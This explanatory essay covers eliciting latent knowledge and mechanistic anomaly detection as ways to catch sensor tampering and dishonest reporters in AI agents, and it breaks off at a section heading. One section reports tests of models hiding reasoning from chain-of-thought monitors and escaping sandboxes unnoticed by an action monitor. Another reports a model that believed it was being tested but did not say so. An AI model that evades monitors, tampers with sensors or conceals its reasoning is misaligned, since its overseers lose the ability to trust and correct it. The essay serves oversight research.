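# Mechanistic anomaly detection as an alternative to eliciting an agent's beliefs

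## What does it mean to ask an AI what it believes, and why is that harder for an agent?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check themselves. The problem comes from how developers build modern AI systems. A neural network is a very large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts in small steps (usually by gradient descent) until the outputs score well on some measure. Because nobody writes the network's knowledge into it or can yet read most of that knowledge out, developers may be unable to tell when an output looks good for a bad reason.

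*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave it its standard form. The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. ARC later proposed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which avoids the problem by checking whether a model produced an output for its usual reasons instead of asking the model questions.

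### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators, such as motors and locks. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera would show if the vault carried them out. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast looks good, as judged by another model that learns from people's ratings of forecast footage.

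This lets the owner benefit from plans too complicated for any human to follow, because the owner only has to judge how the result looks. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, gets the same rating as a plan that keeps the thief out. Making measurements look good without making the measured situation good is called sensor tampering. If tampering is easier than protecting the diamond, a strong enough search will tend to find a plan that tampers, even if no part of the system wants to deceive anyone.

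Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, whatever the model has learned. They think adding more cameras, perhaps cameras that watch each other, is a sensible remedy, but they don't want to rely on it because it may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough, and it commits the owner to an ongoing contest with their own security system.

Christiano and colleagues base their hope on the information inside the predictor. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips. To forecast the footage correctly, including the rip, the predictor must somehow have taken the screen into account, so it already contains the information that would change the owner's mind. In this sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature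 of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that this tracking helps cause the model to score well in training. They consider only plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave borderline cases aside.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

To get at this knowledge, the report adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes that humans can follow, for example ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that it keeps answering correctly when scenes are harder to follow.

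Two very different reporters do equally well on the easy scenes, where people can tell what happened. To show this, the report uses a model in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter called the direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and gives its location in the human's terms. A second reporter, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the footage (including the forecast footage) and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both give the same answers on the easy scenes, so training doesn't favor either one. After a well-hidden theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is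 safe, because a person would think so. Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, since the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher as a result.

Much of the report describes attempts to break this tie. A human could operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the footage with what really happened. Or AI assistants could help the labellers understand more. In each case, a bad reporter could still simulate a better-informed human and miss whatever that human doesn't understand. Christiano and colleagues also tried penalising the human simulator for its complexity, reasoning that translating should be simpler than modelling a whole person. But with a large enough predictor, translating can become more complex than modelling the person. They considered several of these ideas promising, but none worked in the worst case.

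A more recent result suggests that part of the difficulty is built in. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the agent's own best guess. If the question concerns a variable $Y$, an answer $a$ is honest when no other value of $Y$ seems likelier to the agent:

$$a \in \arg\max_{v} \; P_{\text{agent}}(v \mid o).$$

Here $v$ ranges over the possible values of $Y$, $o$ is what the agent observes when it answers, and $P_{\text{agent}}$ gives probabilities under the agent's own causal model of the world, which may be wrong. They then prove two results about training on feedback from humans or any other source. If the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training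 may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided the training method does not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well.

The second theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also leaves room for methods that are not indifferent, such as those that examine the model's internals. The theorem therefore gives fairly little reason for pessimism, but it does give a reason to try methods of that kind.

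### An agent with no forecast to report

The argument so far has depended on the SmartVault having a separate component that only makes predictions. Many agents have no such component. They consist of a policy, a model that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In end-to-end training, developers train the policy on the results of its actions, without separately training a predictor or planner. An end-to-end SmartVault would take in the camera feed and output commands to the actuators. It would receive a reward whenever the later footage looked good, and training would strengthen whatever computation had led to the reward.

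Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, studied a small agent of roughly this kind, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. ("Model-free" means that the developers gave the agent no explicit model of its environment to plan with.) A companion web page, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, describes the architecture. The network encodes the current observation, passes it through three recurrent layers for three rounds of computation, and outputs a score for each action and a "value" estimate, a single number that forecasts how much reward to expect. If an agent guarding a diamond in a vault were rewarded for good-looking footage, that number would be just as high when the footage was a good fake as when the diamond was safe.

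It is unclear what a reporter should read in such a network. The argument that the SmartVault's predictor knows about tampering relied on its accurate forecasts, and this network makes none. A more general sign of knowledge is an internal feature that tracks the fact and helps the model score well, but a policy rewarded for footage gets the same reward whether or not the diamond is still there. It might learn "in situations like this, send these commands" because those commands worked before, without encoding what they do to the diamond. Training would still favour some understanding, since a badly made fake reduces later reward, but trial and error can weed out bad fakes without the network ever representing why they were bad.

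Even the human simulator is hard to adapt to an agent. In the original set-up, it works from a predicted video. Without one, it would have to generate the video itself or guess from the current scene and the chosen action. Labelling also changes, because people can no longer judge a predicted video before anything happens, although they could still run the agent in safe conditions and label what followed.

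Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "belief". Friedl and colleagues distinguish two families of philosophical theory. In representationalist theories, believing something means having an internal representation of it, while dispositionalist theories define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour. On the dispositionalist view, an end-to-end vault that reliably sends the tampering commands might count as believing that the camera will go on showing a diamond. A reporter needs something closer to the representationalist view, because it has to find the belief in the network's activity. Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral by representing an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which the agent may hold explicitly or only implicitly. This is enough to define honesty, but it doesn't specify where in the network to attach a reporter.

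Eliciting beliefs is also difficult when an agent does represent the future. *Two challenges for ELK*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a network may hold many representations that it does not use to make decisions. A system guarding a diamond might keep track of what a thief or a security guard thinks is happening. These views usually agree with the system's own in easy cases, so a reporter could learn to report the wrong one and still pass its training. The post also raises the concern that some knowledge is only implicit, so the reporter has to infer it from what the network does represent. It may then infer too freely, like a student who writes a book report after skipping several chapters. This second problem seems especially serious for a policy, where most of what the agent "knows" about consequences could be implicit.

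Christiano and colleagues discuss learned policies only briefly. In one footnote, they note that a more realistic SmartVault might train a policy or a value function to guide its search. They would want ELK for each of these models and do not think the complication changes the basic picture, but the policy they describe works alongside a predictor. In another footnote, they write that the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to model-free agents, or to anything else trained by gradient descent that has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it in training. This describes the problem correctly, but it applies only if the system has acquired such knowledge, which is in doubt for an agent that outputs only actions.

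The report's appendix on learned optimizers comes closer to the hard case because it covers models that learn or plan while they run, such as a predictor that uses an inner model of the world to choose its next steps of calculation. An end-to-end agent that plans internally would raise a similar problem, since its knowledge would be in an inner model that no developer built or labelled. Christiano and colleagues write that they have "very little idea" how hard ELK will be here. It might be straightforward once the simpler case is solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty. They sketch some approaches, including identifying the inner model and applying ELK to it, but they are pessimistic about this case without further research.

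Christiano returned to policies in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* It allows that a predictive model may be inside a learned policy as well as a planning algorithm, and that sensor tampering can arise in either case. This still assumes that the agent contains a predictive model. The assumption looks reasonable for at least some agents, given the Sokoban work and a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). But whether it holds depends on what training happens to produce, and ARC wanted methods that do not rely on this.

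### From reasons to anomalies

Mechanistic anomaly detection grew out of an idea in the 2021 report about examining the "reasons" for consistency. A reporter's answers should be consistent with each other. If the diamond is in the room at ten minutes, it should usually still be there at eleven. Both the direct translator and the human simulator can be consistent, but for different reasons. The predictor contains some structure that makes diamonds stay put, and the direct translator exposes that structure. The human simulator instead searches for a story that a human would find consistent. If developers could trace why the answers are consistent, they might be able to tell the two apart. Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach that excited them most, but acknowledged that they could not yet define a "reason".

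In November 2022 Christiano published the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu and reports that ARC had shifted almost entirely to this approach. In 2021, reasons were a way to choose between reporters, but the new proposal doesn't need a reporter and instead checks the reason behind the model's own output.

In rough outline, mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) starts with a trusted set of examples on which developers assume the model behaves well for acceptable reasons. They then look for a formal explanation, possibly unreadable to humans, of how the model's weights produce some pattern in its outputs on that set. The mechanisms this explanation relies on are the normal reasons for the pattern. When a new input produces the same pattern, the detector checks whether the normal reasons account for it and flags the output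 if they don't.

In the vault example, the pattern is that the diamond keeps appearing on camera. For a predictor that simulates physics in detail, the normal reason might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the predicted images stay just as steady, but now because the robber chose a fake that matched. The normal reason no longer explains the images, and the detector can flag this without querying the model or locating its belief about the diamond.

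Christiano's abstract version starts from a function $f: X \to \mathbb{R}$, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the forecast shows a safe diamond. Given a trusted set $D$ and a new input $x^*$, the task is to find how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal reasons explain, where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ on $D$. Deciding when to flag an input based on that result is a further problem. This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. The method should flag an ordinary-looking input if the model handles it in a new way, and let a strange input pass if the model handles it in the usual way.

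*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) restates the post's idea for language models, as a way to flag behaviour that departs from expected patterns without knowing in advance what triggers it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed its own methods. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model and to use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour. ARC's aim is still much the same. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks and using them to detect and address misalignment.

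The definition of MAD doesn't mention beliefs or forecasts, and $f$ could measure a property of an action as easily as a property of a video, which makes the method attractive for agents trained end to end. Yet the worked examples in the Alignment Research Center post stay close to prediction. Even its example of a model that turns against its developers is a network trained to predict videos. An explanation of a forecast has a lot to account for: millions of pixels, several cameras that agree, and an object that persists from frame to frame. An explanation of a command to an actuator has much less. An agent might also hold no represented prediction, meaning no forecast encoded in its internal activity that it actually uses and that someone could in principle read out. It is unclear whether a detector could then tell the reasons behind commands that guard the diamond from the reasons behind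 commands that tamper with the camera.

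## Does an agent trained end to end contain predictions at all?

Whether an agent trained end to end contains predictions depends on what counts as containing a prediction. Researchers often ask whether the agent has a "world model", but they use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people have applied it to predictive models of how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. For eliciting beliefs, it is more useful to ask where someone could find a forecast.

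### Represented, recoverable or absent

Suppose a SmartVault trained end to end closes a shutter, which keeps a thief out. The network's activity may have encoded a prediction, roughly "if the shutter closes, the thief stays outside", that helped select the command. A reporter would then have a prediction to read, but would still have to pick it out from everything else in the network.

Alternatively, overseers may be able to recover the forecast from the policy's behaviour even though no part of the network's activity represents it. They could work out how likely the shutter is to hold by giving the policy many different goals and watching its choices. But a reporter that reads the activity behind a single command might find no forecast.

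The policy may instead run on learned responses, closing the shutter when a certain shape appears at the door because doing so earned reward in training. In that case, we can't infer from its choices what the shutter does. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could arise from loops of perception and action like this one, with the world as its own best model. If the vault works this way, it has no beliefs about consequences to elicit, and overseers would have to find out for themselves what happened to the diamond.

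One agent can combine these. A policy might represent where the thief is heading but have only a learned response for the commands that affect the camera. So evidence that an agent predicts some things doesn't show that it predicts what its overseers care about.

### A world model recovered from choices

The most general result on this question is a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can infer from its choices how its environment works, to within a bounded error. The result doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent.

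The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ doesn't change over time. A world model, in this setting, is an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of those probabilities.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal along with the history so far. A simple goal is to reach some state, either in the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain several of these in order, and the number of links is the goal's depth. Goals can also be either-or, so that the agent succeeds by completing one chain or the other. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$, the agent does nearly as well as the best possible policy:

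$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

Here $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate relative to that best policy. For $n > 1$, the error in the recovered world model then satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To get the estimate, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a series of choices that work like bets. They pick a state, an action and a possible outcome, and set a goal that requires the agent to go to the state, take the action and see what happens, $n$ times. The agent can succeed in either of two ways: the outcome occurs at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. It can't pursue both, so its actions show which one it has chosen. When $r$ is low, a good agent pursues "more than $r$", and as $r$ rises it switches to "at most $r$".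 An optimal agent switches at the median number of occurrences, which is about $n$ times the probability of the outcome. If it switches at $r = 30$ with 100 trials, the probability is about 0.3.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the bound is about 0.075 for a transition that happens half the time. Reducing the bound to 0.0075 requires goals about a hundred times as deep. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the bound for the same agent is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with any failure rate above zero, or a finite horizon, may not need to learn some unlikely transitions. This matters for the SmartVault because its overseers most want to know about unusual events, such as a swapped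 diamond.

However, the method can still work on agents that violate its assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the agents could handle.

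The theorem doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent of this kind. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal state next. If closing the shutter beats leaving it open, the agent will close it whether the shutter works 90% of the time or 20%, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. A policy that responds to each camera frame separately, with no longer-term aim, could be an agent of this kind.

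An end-to-end SmartVault probably wouldn't be so short-sighted, since its reward comes from later footage. But it may not meet the theorem's conditions either. It has one goal, to keep the footage looking good, and it may have no input for giving it another. The proof requires competence only at a particular set of $n$ either-or goals, but a policy trained on a single task has no obvious reason to be good at those.

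The assumption of full observation also fits ELK poorly, because ELK is hard precisely when the camera doesn't show everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and also proves that less general agents contain enough information for someone to compute a model of their environment. This makes it more plausible that real agents contain recoverable forecasts, but it doesn't make it easier to build a reporter that reveals them.

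### Why recoverable does not imply represented

Suppose an agent chooses its actions by looking them up in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal. This agent meets the theorem's conditions perfectly, and the betting procedure would recover its environment's probabilities with an error of about $1/n$. Yet no entry in the table is a probability, and looking up an entry involves no forecast. The information about probabilities lies in how the entries differ between goals, including goals that the agent isn't pursuing, and a reporter given access to a single decision would get only one entry.

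Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say they prove that the policy contains a world model, but they don't show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They also write that the activations (a network's internal activity) of any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true of the activations across all possible inputs, but the activations behind a particular command need not contain a forecast of what the command will do.

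A real network is much smaller than such a table, so one that handles a huge number of goals can't memorise an answer to each. Working out consequences may be the most compact way to get the answers right. This seems like a good reason to expect very general agents to represent some predictions. It is a weaker reason for an agent with a narrow task, and the theorem doesn't establish that either kind of agent represents predictions.

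The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. The procedure estimates how the environment really behaves, and it works because a competent agent's choices have to fit the facts. The standard version of the theorem isn't designed to find an agent's mistaken views about its environment. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own view by assuming instead that the agent performs well according to its own world model, but this presupposes that it has one, which is the point in dispute. The procedure can also miss knowledge, because an agent might model its world accurately but plan badly. Looking inside the network could then reveal more than the agent's choices do.

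### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues examined the internals of an agent that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Looking ahead should therefore help an agent play well.

Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen concept in a network's activity. The probes could decode two concepts about the agent's future moves at each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. This worked using only the activity for the square in question, which suggests that the network keeps something like a map with the intended moves marked on it. The decoded moves tended to form connected routes, which the agent built up over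 successive rounds of computation.

A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use. To check whether the agent used what the probes found, Bush and colleagues added to its activity the patterns that the probes associated with particular moves at particular squares. These edits could make the agent form and carry out a different plan, such as taking a longer route than usual. They also found that the plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra computation before it moved.

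This meets the definition of a represented prediction. Richens and colleagues raise two general worries about this type of evidence. They argue that expecting behaviour to change consistently after an edit comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal world model, and they point out that a probe can make it unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. These worries seem less pressing in the Sokoban case, because linear probes are too simple to do much planning themselves and the edits could easily have had no effect on the route.

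How far the result generalises is less clear. Bush and colleagues ran preliminary tests on an agent of the same design that plays Mini PacMan. They found little sign of the step-direction concept that had worked in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they found a related concept that probes could decode, and the agent again seemed to form connected routes gradually. But this agent seemed to have no fixed planning horizon, whereas the Sokoban agent appears to plan to the end of the level. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent plans with a different concept that only correlates with the one they probed for, which would explain the fairly low probe scores.

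Even in a small game, the obvious probe failed when the task changed, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the agent didn't plan. Someone studying the SmartVault would have to guess how the network represents diamonds, screens and thieves, and its architecture may have no convenient map of the room.

Sokoban also has nothing hidden. The forecasts concern the agent's own moves and the boxes it pushes, so researchers can label a probe's training data by watching what the agent does next. They couldn't do this for a theft that no camera records. The Sokoban study is therefore good evidence that training on rewards alone can lead an agent to represent predictions, but it offers little evidence that an agent would represent the truth behind a faked image.

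### Agents that can state what they expect

Most of today's agents are language models, and the worry that an agent contains no forecasts is less serious for them. Developers first train these models to predict text, including a lot about what happens when people do things, and only later train them on the results of their own actions. Before running a command, a language model can also write in its reasoning text, called a chain of thought, that it expects the command to delete a file. If the chain of thought were complete and accurate, overseers could read the agent's expectations directly and would have much less need for a reporter.

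The text is becoming a less reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests advanced models before their release. In its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. According to the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

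*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the results of an AISI test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

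The mathematics result means that an agent could work through a long chain of consequences without writing any of it down. But a model can hardly solve a 40-minute problem without computing intermediate results somewhere, so the result also suggests that there is more inside the network to read. A mathematics test can't settle whether those internal steps include forecasts of what the agent's actions will do.

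*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues found at OpenAI that models reason better without writing if initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how well overseers can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

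Watching actions alone isn't an easy substitute. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor was given their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which occurred in 64% of all runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

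### Translating internal activity into text

If less of an agent's thinking appears in its text, overseers could try to translate its internal activity into words instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their method starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of a vector of the model's activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The copies are trained together and rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

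This avoids one of the main difficulties with the reporter in ELK, since no human has to label what the model believes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed that someone was testing it but did not say so. They backed up these findings with other methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative over training in all three models they studied.

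The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though. A description could help to reconstruct the activity and still mislead a human reader, perhaps because the two copies have come to use some phrase in an unusual way. The copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model, so it may also add details that are plausible in context but absent from the activity. Even a correct description may report something that the model encodes but doesn't use. These are reasons to check each description against other evidence, for instance by editing the activity and seeing whether the agent acts differently, as Bush and colleagues did.

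Anthropic is putting more effort into methods that read a model's activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that overseers who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects the activity directly. Such monitoring would help most with agents that represent their forecasts. If a vault policy has only learned to close the shutter when a certain shape appears, even a perfect translation of its activity would contain the shape and the command but nothing about the diamond.

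## What is the "reason" for a model's output, and can it be written down?

In mechanistic anomaly detection, a computer has to check new outputs against the normal reasons for a model's behaviour, so a researcher's description of what the model seems to be doing isn't enough. A mathematical proof would be precise enough, but in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post that introduced the method, Christiano doubts that anyone could find one for a complex predictor. In the vault example, someone would have to prove from the network's weights that a diamond present at one moment is likely to be there at the next. ARC therefore wants something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. This is also a formal object that follows rules, but it supports only a best guess, which later arguments can overturn.

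### Start from independence, then correct

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, build heuristic arguments from a guess that mathematicians and physicists make all the time. If you know the average values of two quantities $X$ and $Y$, but nothing about any link between them, you estimate the average of their product by multiplying the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

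Some pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ and $x+2$ were prime independently of each other, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs below $N$. But when $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known corrections lower the estimate, but the net effect is to raise it by about 30%.

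The same starting guess predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A heuristic argument can assign a high probability to a false conclusion until someone notices a missing connection like this, and its probabilities don't include that risk.

The idea carries over to neural networks. Take a network with a single input $x$, which has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and two units that both copy it, so $a = x$ and $b = x$. Each unit averages 0, so independence predicts a mean product of 0. The true mean of $ab$ is the mean of $x^2$, which is 1. The covariance of the two units, which measures how far they vary together, supplies exactly what is missing:

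$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = 0 \cdot 0 + 1 = 1.$$

The argument for the corrected answer is one line long. The product is positive on average because both units take their value from the same input.

We can also ask whether this reason applies to a particular input. When $x = 2$, both units equal 2 and the product is 4. Suppose on some unusual input, again with $x = 2$, another part of the network sets $b$ to 2 regardless of $x$. The product is still 4, but $b$ is no longer a copy of $x$, so the reason doesn't apply.

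For a network with many layers, covariance propagation repeats the correction at each layer. It starts with the means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the inputs. Multiplying the inputs by a weight matrix $W$ changes these to exactly $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. For this step, the method treats the function's inputs as normally distributed, calculates the means and covariances of its outputs, and passes them to the next layer.

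Covariances miss some connections. Let $x$ be standard normal again and let $y = x^2 - 1$. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is 0, even though $x$ completely determines $y$. Using only means and covariances, we would estimate the mean of $x^2y$ as 0, but it is actually 2. The difference is a third-order cumulant. Cumulants are statistics that include means (first order) and covariances (second order), and the higher orders measure how a distribution departs from a normal one. Cumulant propagation carries them through the network up to a chosen order. Higher orders usually make the estimate more accurate but require more computation.

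### An estimator that reads arguments

These methods fix in advance which corrections to include. ARC would like a general procedure, which it calls a heuristic estimator, that accepts any valid argument. Like a proof checker, it works out what follows from the arguments it receives and doesn't look for arguments itself. Given a mathematical expression $Y$ and arguments $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$, it returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m)$. Unlike a proof checker, which reaches no verdict until it receives a valid proof, it always returns a number.

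The Alignment Research Center's 2024 *Research update* gives a simple example. Let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, the sensible estimate is 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. An argument that calculates the digit for $\sqrt{101}$, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and a second that calculates the digit for $\sqrt{102}$, which is 4, returns it to 90. The estimate equals $Y$ once all twenty digits have been calculated.

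It is harder to say how an estimator should behave in general. Christiano and colleagues' 2022 paper lists six conditions, including that the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates and that repeating an argument should change nothing. Reasonable-looking rules can break even the simplest of these conditions. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and that nobody can prove anything more about them. A rule that estimates every quantity as the midpoint of its tightest provable bounds gives ½ for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest equal 0.

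In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they called their own simple attempt inadequate. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed the further principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is probably too low, the estimate should already be higher. They tried to make this precise by requiring errors to average out over many expressions, but they ran into obstacles on fairly simple problems, rejected that version, and left open how to state the principle correctly.

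Even a good estimator can become less accurate when it receives a valid argument. In the square-root example, learning about one unusually high digit raises the estimate, which is a mistake if the remaining digits happen to be low. This matters for anomaly detection because a selective set of true arguments could make an output look well explained when it isn't. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues posed the open problem of finding an estimator that accepts intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

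### Gliders

ARC's most detailed example of a reason comes from the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells that all update at once at each timestep according to simple rules. A pattern of five live cells called a glider moves through empty space, reappearing one cell to the right and one cell down after four timesteps.

Suppose some scientists know none of this and have only two sensors, A and B, each of which reports whether the cell beneath it is alive. The sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes A reaches B 100 timesteps later. The scientists notice that B often fires 100 timesteps after A, which they call an A-B pattern. They train a model to generate realistic sensor readings, and it reproduces the pattern. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 timesteps, and outputting what each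 sensor would report.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, the A-B pattern would occur on $0.1\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0001\%$ of timesteps. It actually occurs on 0.01%, 100 times as often. An argument that treats every cell as independent can't explain the excess.

A better argument adds a sequence of events in which the five cells of a glider appear in a position to pass A and then B, and nothing gets in the way. Multiplying rough probabilities for these steps gives an A-B pattern on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is 40 times the independent estimate but less than half the true rate. A more careful calculation that allowed for how live cells cluster and settle could be more accurate, but even the crude one includes a mechanism that produces the pattern.

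To find out whether a glider caused a particular A-B pattern, we check whether the steps of the argument held, meaning that the five cells appeared in the model's grid and the path was clear. If so, a glider explains the pattern. If two separate gliders happened to hit the sensors 100 timesteps apart, the readings would look identical but the argument would fail. Similarly, sensor tampering can produce the expected readings even though the usual argument for them fails.

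This argument is easy to check because it is a short list of events. An argument made of thousands of cumulants describes averages over many inputs, and it is much less clear what it means for such an argument to "hold" on a single input. The glider argument may also fail when a real glider forms in an unusual way, although ARC has considered using the two sensors to triangulate the glider itself.

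### No one has to understand the explanation

The scientists could learn what a glider is by studying the glider argument, but the check doesn't require this, because a program can compare the argument's steps with what happened in the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Most interpretability research instead aims for an account of part of a network that a person can follow.

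The explanation also doesn't require anyone to name a belief. In a reply to a reader of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano discusses a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's system would never output the word "trying", but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games the program wasn't trying to win, because a proper explanation has to include whatever makes it play badly. The same would apply to an agent that chooses moves without representing where they lead. The explanation would use whatever mechanisms the network has, whether or not any of them predicts outcomes.

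If people can't read the explanation, they can't judge whether the reason it records is a good one. They have to rely entirely on having chosen the trusted set well.

### Finding an explanation for a large model

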